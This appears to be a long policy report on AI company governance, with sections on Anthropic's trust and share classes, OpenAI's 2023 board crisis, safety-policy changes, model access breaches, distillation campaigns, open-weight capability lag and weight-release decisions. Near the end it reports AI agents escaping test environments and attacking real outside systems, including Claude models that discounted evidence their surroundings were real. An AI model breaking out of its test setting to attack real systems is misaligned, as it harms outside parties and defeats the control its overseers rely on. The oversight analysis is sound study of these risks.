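| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Nonprofit control | A charity appoints the company's directors | The charity's board and state attorneys general |
| Purpose trust | Trustees hold powers for a stated purpose instead of for particular people | Whoever the trust agreement names |
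| Special share class | One holder has fixed voting rights, however few shares it owns | The holder |
| Published safety policy | The company announces tests, safeguards and conditions for going ahead | Mainly the company's own board |

Of everyone in the last column, only the attorneys general represent the general public.

### What public benefit law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must serve its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed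 in October before selling shares to the public.

Someone who thinks the directors have neglected the company's public purpose can sue only as a shareholder. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so an investment fund could easily bring a case, but a member of the public normally could not. The court would then apply a test that is lenient to the directors, who meet their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve.

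If Anthropic's board delayed a new model for six months because of a worrying test result, and shareholders sued over the lost revenue, the directors could answer that the law required them to consider the public. If they launched the model despite the result, they could answer that the revenue pays for safety research and that a weaker Anthropic would leave the field to careless rivals. A court would probably accept either answer. Public benefit status therefore gives directors valuable permission to put safety first, but rarely forces them to. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes the form as requiring directors to balance interests without prescribing the outcome.

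A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has required approval from only a majority of the voting shares, down from two thirds. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### How the votes divide at Anthropic

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the basic form is so weak. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's special class of shares gives it the power to elect directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees were to choose a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim is to give directors incentives to balance profit and public benefit when their decisions have consequences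 far beyond the company.

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, it had five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' and employees' ordinary holdings | 49.9% of general votes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
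| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

General votes cover most shareholder decisions. If investors propose a new director and every Class A share supports the proposal, the founders can still defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares doesn't help the investors, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

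No single founder controls the 50.1%, because each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can normally decide, although some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Outside investors can decide an election only when the founders disagree. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly, a candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes and win.

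Some of the 49.9% belongs to the seven founders rather than to outsiders. Their holdings, listed in a table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options and stock awards. They can vote these shares however they like.

The board has seven seats. In practice, the founders fill three through the general vote, and the trust fills the other four. But Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that one of the trust's four appointments needs a further approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders, and need someone else's consent to fill the fourth, which gives them a majority.

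The exception to the founders' control covers only the trust's four board seats, whereas in September Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as covering board elections. According to the same report, the founders' power depends on at least three of them keeping a minimum number of shares. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say, so any minimum must be very low. This matters because all seven founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

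### Who sits on the trust, and what they can do

The trust has five seats, four of which were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January, but he was no longer a trustee at the time of the filing.

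Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Shareholders and other outsiders have no say, but the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run that committee, but companies controlled by one shareholder can claim an exemption. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic such a company, and according to a Reuters report on KSL, it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does mean that an executive whom the trust is supposed to oversee learns early who may join it.

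The trustees do not run Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves but can elect directors who might. They also give advice, and reportedly helped limit access to the company's Mythos model. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them in time to stop it. If the release were a week away, persuasion would be their only realistic option.

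Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him. Anthropic promises expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and AI safety is the hardest of these to find among the four trustees. Trustees with careers in other fields may be more independent of the AI industry, but they will rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something is wrong.

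### Changing or overruling the trust

Long before the listing, critics suspected that shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes lawyers describing a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers also said that the company can go to court to enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so members of the public could not sue if the trustees neglected their job.

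According to the machine-compiled Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's earlier charter required 85% of the voting power to change the trust, or alternatively 75% of the founders' voting stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reads that charter as giving the trust stronger protection. On this reading, the trust's shares last until the trust converts them, and Anthropic can't take away the trust's powers before then. The post's author found this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' failsafe.

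Gioino (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* on a Harvard paper's argument that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The new share structure makes that headline misleading, because outside investors together now hold less than half of the general vote and can't form any majority without the founders.

The greater threat to the trust comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, since Business Standard had described those as tie-breakers on some issues. Founders and employees acting together would need no outside investors, so the old 85% figure doesn't show how hard this route would be. If an 85% rule applied to today's general votes, the founders would need about 70% of the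 Class A votes.

There is a good argument for such a route, because four trustees who appoint their own colleagues could make a terrible mistake, and someone should be able to correct it. Employees also understand the technology and may care about the mission. But they own ordinary shares too, and the value of those shares could fall sharply if the trust slowed the company down. If the trustees and the founders disagreed over a profitable model, the employees' votes would affect their own wealth.

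### When the founders leave

The founders' power ends some time after fewer than three of them remain, but until then it can become very concentrated. With three founders left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote on any matter that needed only a simple majority among the founders.

Lichtenberg reported in October that the Class F share arrangement would end once the number had stayed below three for 90 days. Libnanews describes a longer process in the final prospectus. A 450-day transition follows the 90 days, and Anthropic then takes the share back without payment. The whole process takes about a year and a half. Other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end the arrangement.

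Class A shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust would keep its four seats and become the strongest force in the company. The board would also have three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Even if a hostile buyer managed to remove the trust as well, it would need two annual elections to replace most of the seven directors.

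Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the share passed to someone not committed to the mission. The public would then rely on the directors' duty to balance interests, which courts will seldom enforce against a board that keeps good records.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its own company

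OpenAI's directors had more formal power in November 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. Their nonprofit board controlled the business and had no duty to maximise profits. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he returned to the job within five days.

The directors had acted within their legal rights, but the company could not function without people who opposed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff held valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Had the board held out, it might have kept control of a company that had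 lost most of its staff. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Whether this was a defeat for the mission depends partly on whether the dismissal was justified. The board never fully explained the dismissal in public, and so lost support among people who might have agreed with it. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Either way, the crisis shows that directors can hold all the formal power and still lose to staff, investors and a supplier.

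Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors at the time that the same thing could not happen there. He was right that they couldn't vote out the trust's directors, but Microsoft couldn't have voted out OpenAI's directors either. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in shares that carry no general voting rights. Both also supply it with computing power. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Nothing suggests that a supplier has used those rights to influence the company. But a board that dismissed the chief executive would still need those suppliers' patience, with about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falling due in the twelve months from October 2026.

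Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in the listing, so it could survive a disagreement with one backer for longer than OpenAI could have in 2023. But its employees now own shares they can eventually sell on a stock exchange, and they can see every day what a dispute with the board is costing them.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and its control of the business was an enormously valuable asset. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

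OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, on terms that included these:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
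- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before making significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than Anthropic's in two ways. The committee can stop a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only advise or change the board. The safety rule also removes the balancing of interests that makes ordinary public benefit law permissive, so a director who voted to release a dangerous model for the expected revenue would breach a specific obligation.

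But a strong power is little use if its holders don't want to use it. At the start, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also received a stake in the company, about 26%, so any decision that reduced OpenAI's value would shrink the foundation's charitable fund.

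The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's commitments in court on the public's behalf, but they are elected politicians with many other duties and few AI specialists. They probably had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their cooperation to raise money in the form it wanted, whereas now they have to notice a problem before they can act.

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. Gioino reports that a jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Musk was poorly placed to represent the public, since he owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI. But he could also spend more on lawyers than any other donor, and he still lost. Anyone designing a mission lock would be unwise to rely on former supporters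 to enforce it.

### DeepMind's attempt to bind its owner

After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to such a structure. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind.

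Google already owned DeepMind and had little reason to give up control. Anthropic created the trust's shares in 2023, while it was still raising money from investors who could accept the arrangement or invest elsewhere. OpenAI's restructuring falls between the two, since the nonprofit already had control and the attorneys general could help it resist pressure to give that control up. A company that wants a strong mission lock should therefore set it up before its investors can block it.

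### How Anthropic's safety promise changed

A mission as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" is too vague to determine whether a company should train a particular model. Anthropic tried to be more specific with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to put those safeguards in place.

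Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors continued. It separated the precautions Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and relied more on public reports about risks and plans. *Who Elected Anthropic*, a critical essay, quotes the company's argument that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research.

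The race model gives this reasoning some support, because a company that drops out leaves the race to teams that may take more risks. Withdrawing a promise the company no longer intends to keep also has some merit, because outsiders who believed in the pause might otherwise have relied on it in their plans.

The essay answers that "a constraint you can always explain your way out of is not a constraint". It adds that Anthropic's lobbying, influence on policy debates and need for capital help create the competition it offers as an excuse. This criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic's progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. But the company has little influence over what developers in China do, and they would still be there if it paused.

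The timing is a bigger problem for Anthropic. It already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that some of them would not stop when it did. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. By 2026 pausing would have hurt far more, and Anthropic withdrew the promise, as a sceptic in 2023 would have predicted. Its reason may be a good one, but the same reason would justify abandoning almost any burdensome safety measure that rivals had not adopted.

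None of the legal devices prevented Anthropic from removing its best-known safety promise. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the company could do this without breaking a rule. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties if they don't, which makes it harder to ignore a policy secretly. But the law does little to stop a company from weakening its framework, because it allows changes as long as the company publishes the new version and explains why.

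The October filing continued this trend. In the founders' letter, which Vonk summarises, Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly to make its systems safer, even if it loses ground to competitors. This is a much weaker commitment than the duty it accepted in 2023. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company won't limit its pace unilaterally, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it may lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and Amodei wants governments and companies to limit the same development.

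### Signs that a mission lock is failing

A charter's protection may weaken over the years even if its text stays the same, so an overseer should track changes in the people and promises around it. Vacancies are easy to check. A trust that leaves seats empty, or repeatedly fills them with people management suggested, will slowly lose its ability to disagree with management. So will a supervisory board that comes to share most of its members with the company it supervises.

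Changes to rules deserve the most suspicion when they come just before the rules would have applied. If a company raises a danger threshold shortly before testing a model that would have crossed it, the timing matters more than the official explanation. An overseer can keep every version of the safety policy and compare each change with the release schedule. Small revisions are easy to defend individually, and it may take the whole series to show that none of them went against the company's interests.

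Departures can provide an earlier warning because employees see things outsiders don't. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a similar warning. One unhappy researcher may be wrong or have lost an internal argument, but several departures in the same year, all from teams that can delay a release, would be much harder to dismiss, especially if the company had made former staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

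The most telling sign of whether a public mission binds a company is how the company treats an overseer who refuses something. A good steward should be able to name decisions that its trustees or safety committee changed, and what the company gave up as a result. If there are none after several years of frequent releases, either management has made no serious mistakes or nobody with the power to stop one has been willing to use it. If an overseer does refuse something and soon afterwards loses their seat, budget or access to information, the mechanism binding the company to its mission has already failed.

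## Keeping an exclusive model exclusive

Trustees and safety committees can control only what their own company does. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public only until someone else can use an equally capable one, which can happen in four ways.

| How others get the ability | What they get | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A full working copy | Nothing about the copy itself |
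| Unauthorised use | The model's answers, while access lasts | Shut the intruders out |
| Distillation | A model with some of the same abilities | Block accounts, but not recover what they collected |
| Independent replication | A different model that is about as capable | Very little |

### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can do everything with it that an open release would allow. Weights have also leaked after being shared with only a limited group. In February 2023, Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

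The largest models are harder to steal because of their size. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Someone stealing a closed model of that size would have to get the data out unnoticed and then find the hardware to run it. The company can slow a thief by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take about five months. But the limit won't stop an employee with the authority to lift it, so an overseer should ask how many people have that authority and whether any of them can use it alone.

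A stolen model that can already help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even as it falls behind the company's newer models.

### The breach of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to a small group of organisations. A few people in a private online forum started using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

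*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the group reportedly gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

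The group could use the model but is not known to have obtained its weights, so Anthropic could still end the access. It is more worrying that the access lasted so long, because Anthropic had either not noticed the intruders or failed to shut them out. The public learned about them from a news story.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people can use a model, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. With 200 people it is 18%. Lindner also concluded, without direct evidence, that China must already have got in.

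### Distillation through fake accounts

Others can distil a model without breaking into the company that owns it, because a company that sells access to a model gives customers outputs they can train on. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with its Claude models, and does not sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude anyway, in separate campaigns.

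| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy customer. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. The laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

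Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Competitors may therefore start training on a model's answers within a day of its general release. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

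It is much harder to tell how much distillation helped. Anthropic's announcement attributes the Chinese laboratories' progress "in significant part" to abilities taken from American models, but does not measure the effect. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and uses the claim to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The claim is unlikely to apply equally to all three laboratories, since DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

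Distillation may copy some abilities much better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a US official's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, and suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about questions that model refused to answer. If so, a company's safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to its competitors. Restricting access should slow it further, because distillers could collect few answers, but the company would give up most of the revenue from general sales.

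### How long replication takes

Competitors can also build a similar model themselves, and once a company announces a new ability, they know it is possible. In August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Zhipu was not among the laboratories Anthropic had accused in February, although this does not prove that it used no one else's answers.

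Researchers measure this delay as capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match what the best closed models could already do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Models attempted 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The difficulty ranged from technically minded novices to experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.
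- **Simulated networks.** Models tried to take over a simulated company network by completing a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, but considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

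Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures general ability instead, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, a rule that favours open models. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

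### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other visible parts of software, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

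A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results that looked very different. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The leading American models achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

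On the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable American models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. Moonshot has since published the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

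The lead was still large for cyberattacks, which are a major reason for restricting a model. A steward who relied on the web design results would have wrongly concluded that its lead was over.

### Why the estimates differ

Several other groups have measured the lag. Barry applied Epoch's approach to cyber tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lyptus Research compared models by how long their tasks would take human security experts (described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). In December, Raschka used a general index of progress to count the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

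| Source | Type of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from which tests the developers could see in advance. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test without improving it as much for other work. Epoch suspects that makers of open models do this more, so its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

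The lag also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones, as in AISI's results. A slightly less reliable model may do almost as well on a single step but much worse over 32. A model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish all 32 in 52% of attempts, while one that does so 94% of the time would finish in only 14%.

A model's test results also depend on the time and money available for each test. Lyptus found that raising the limit from two million tokens (short pieces of text) to ten million let GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, handle tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. Open models are often cheap enough to run for longer. AISI put the cost of one long attack on its simulated network at about $85 for Anthropic's older models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model is weaker, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with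 it for the price of one with an older Anthropic model.

But most people can't run the largest open models on their own machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model for a single server scored about 10 points below the top model on one general index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A lone attacker without much money may therefore be further behind than the headline figures suggest, unless they rent access.

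### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI found that the cyber lag had fallen from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven. Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject. Barry's October figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so this is not evidence that the cyber lag grew again.

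Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, argues that the lag is shrinking. By its calculation, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models, and the lag was about 4.4 months in September. If both rates continued, open models would catch up about eleven months later. That seems doubtful, because open models would have to keep improving faster even when they had almost nothing left to learn from closed ones.

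The lag of open models behind closed ones grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, then falls suddenly, so short-term changes are easy to mistake for a trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the older closed model had changed. In Raschka's data, major open releases since 2024 have mostly arrived two to six months behind, without a steady trend. A steward planning around the lag could reasonably assume three months for general ability and about six for cyberattacks, but should not count on more.

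The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. If the US government stopped only American companies from publishing weights, the overall lag would stay at about three months, because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

All these figures compare models that people outside the company can use or at least test. Companies often have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer. Suppose a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The company has been ahead for seven months, but its customers have had only four months to prepare. The three months before release protect others only if the company uses them to fix flaws or gives outside defenders early access.

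### What a six-month lead can achieve

The best use of a lead in cyber ability is to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. If defenders fix a share r of the remaining known flaws each month, (1 − r)ᵐ of the original total will remain after m months. At 20% a month, 80% remain after one month, 64% after two and about 26% after six.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after 3 months | Fixed after 6 months | Fixed after 9 months |
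|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 61% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 87% |
| 40% | 78% | 95% | 99% |

With a six-month lead, doubling the share of remaining flaws fixed each month from 10% to 20% fixes more flaws than extending the lead by three months. Governments and companies can therefore gain a lot by paying for more people to repair software. Still, vetted defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. At 20% a month, about 2,600 of 10,000 would still be open after six months. Attackers may need only one of them, so defenders should fix the most dangerous flaws first.

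Defenders also have less than the full six-month lead to make repairs. If it takes a month to give them access and another month for the last fixes to reach users, four months remain. At a rate of 20% of the remaining flaws per month, the share fixed falls from 74% to 59%. A published fix can also help attackers at first, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

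In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questions how much the lead matters. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert still largely holds his view, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

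His evidence doesn't settle what a leak in April would have done. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, a head start they would not have had if everyone had got the model at once. The relatively quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked.

### When a company's own model gets out

Some of the failures of 2026 involved no thief or competitor. OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, among other targets. Hugging Face fended off the attack, but The Decoder reports that this took real effort.

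Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

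None of these companies is known to have lost its weights in these incidents, but models that were meant to stay inside a test attacked outsiders. An overseer should therefore check a company's test environments as carefully as its list of approved users, and ask how long the company took to notice each escape.

Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model's weights were public, so Hugging Face could use them without being on any company's list of approved defenders.

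## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Attackers could download the published weights of GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face could. A developer considering such a release has to estimate who will gain more from it, knowing that it can never take the model back. The decision breaks down into five steps:

1. Name a specific harm and the people who might cause it.
2. Measure how much the model would add to what those people can already do.
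3. Find out whether the model's safeguards would survive publication.
4. Compare the added harm with the benefits of publishing.
5. Allow for mistakes in the first four steps, since nobody can recall the weights.

### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes assessing it separately for each kind of misuse. An analyst describes the attackers and their methods, the risk that already exists, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

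Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those studies did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Under the framework, the marginal risk differed by type of harm. It was considerable for fake sexual images of other people. People had long used Photoshop to make them, but open image generators let anyone do it without skill, and victims had already come forward.

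An earlier assessment rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because security teams have better access to their own systems than attackers do. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models can now build complete exploits without human help, so a developer today would have to assess this risk again.

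The answer also depends on the baseline, the tools people would have without the release. In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, and 4 of them would succeed using a new model with its safeguards removed. The developer will not publish any model that adds more than one success a year.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Successes a year without the release | Successes the release adds | Publish? |
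|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 1 | 3 | No |
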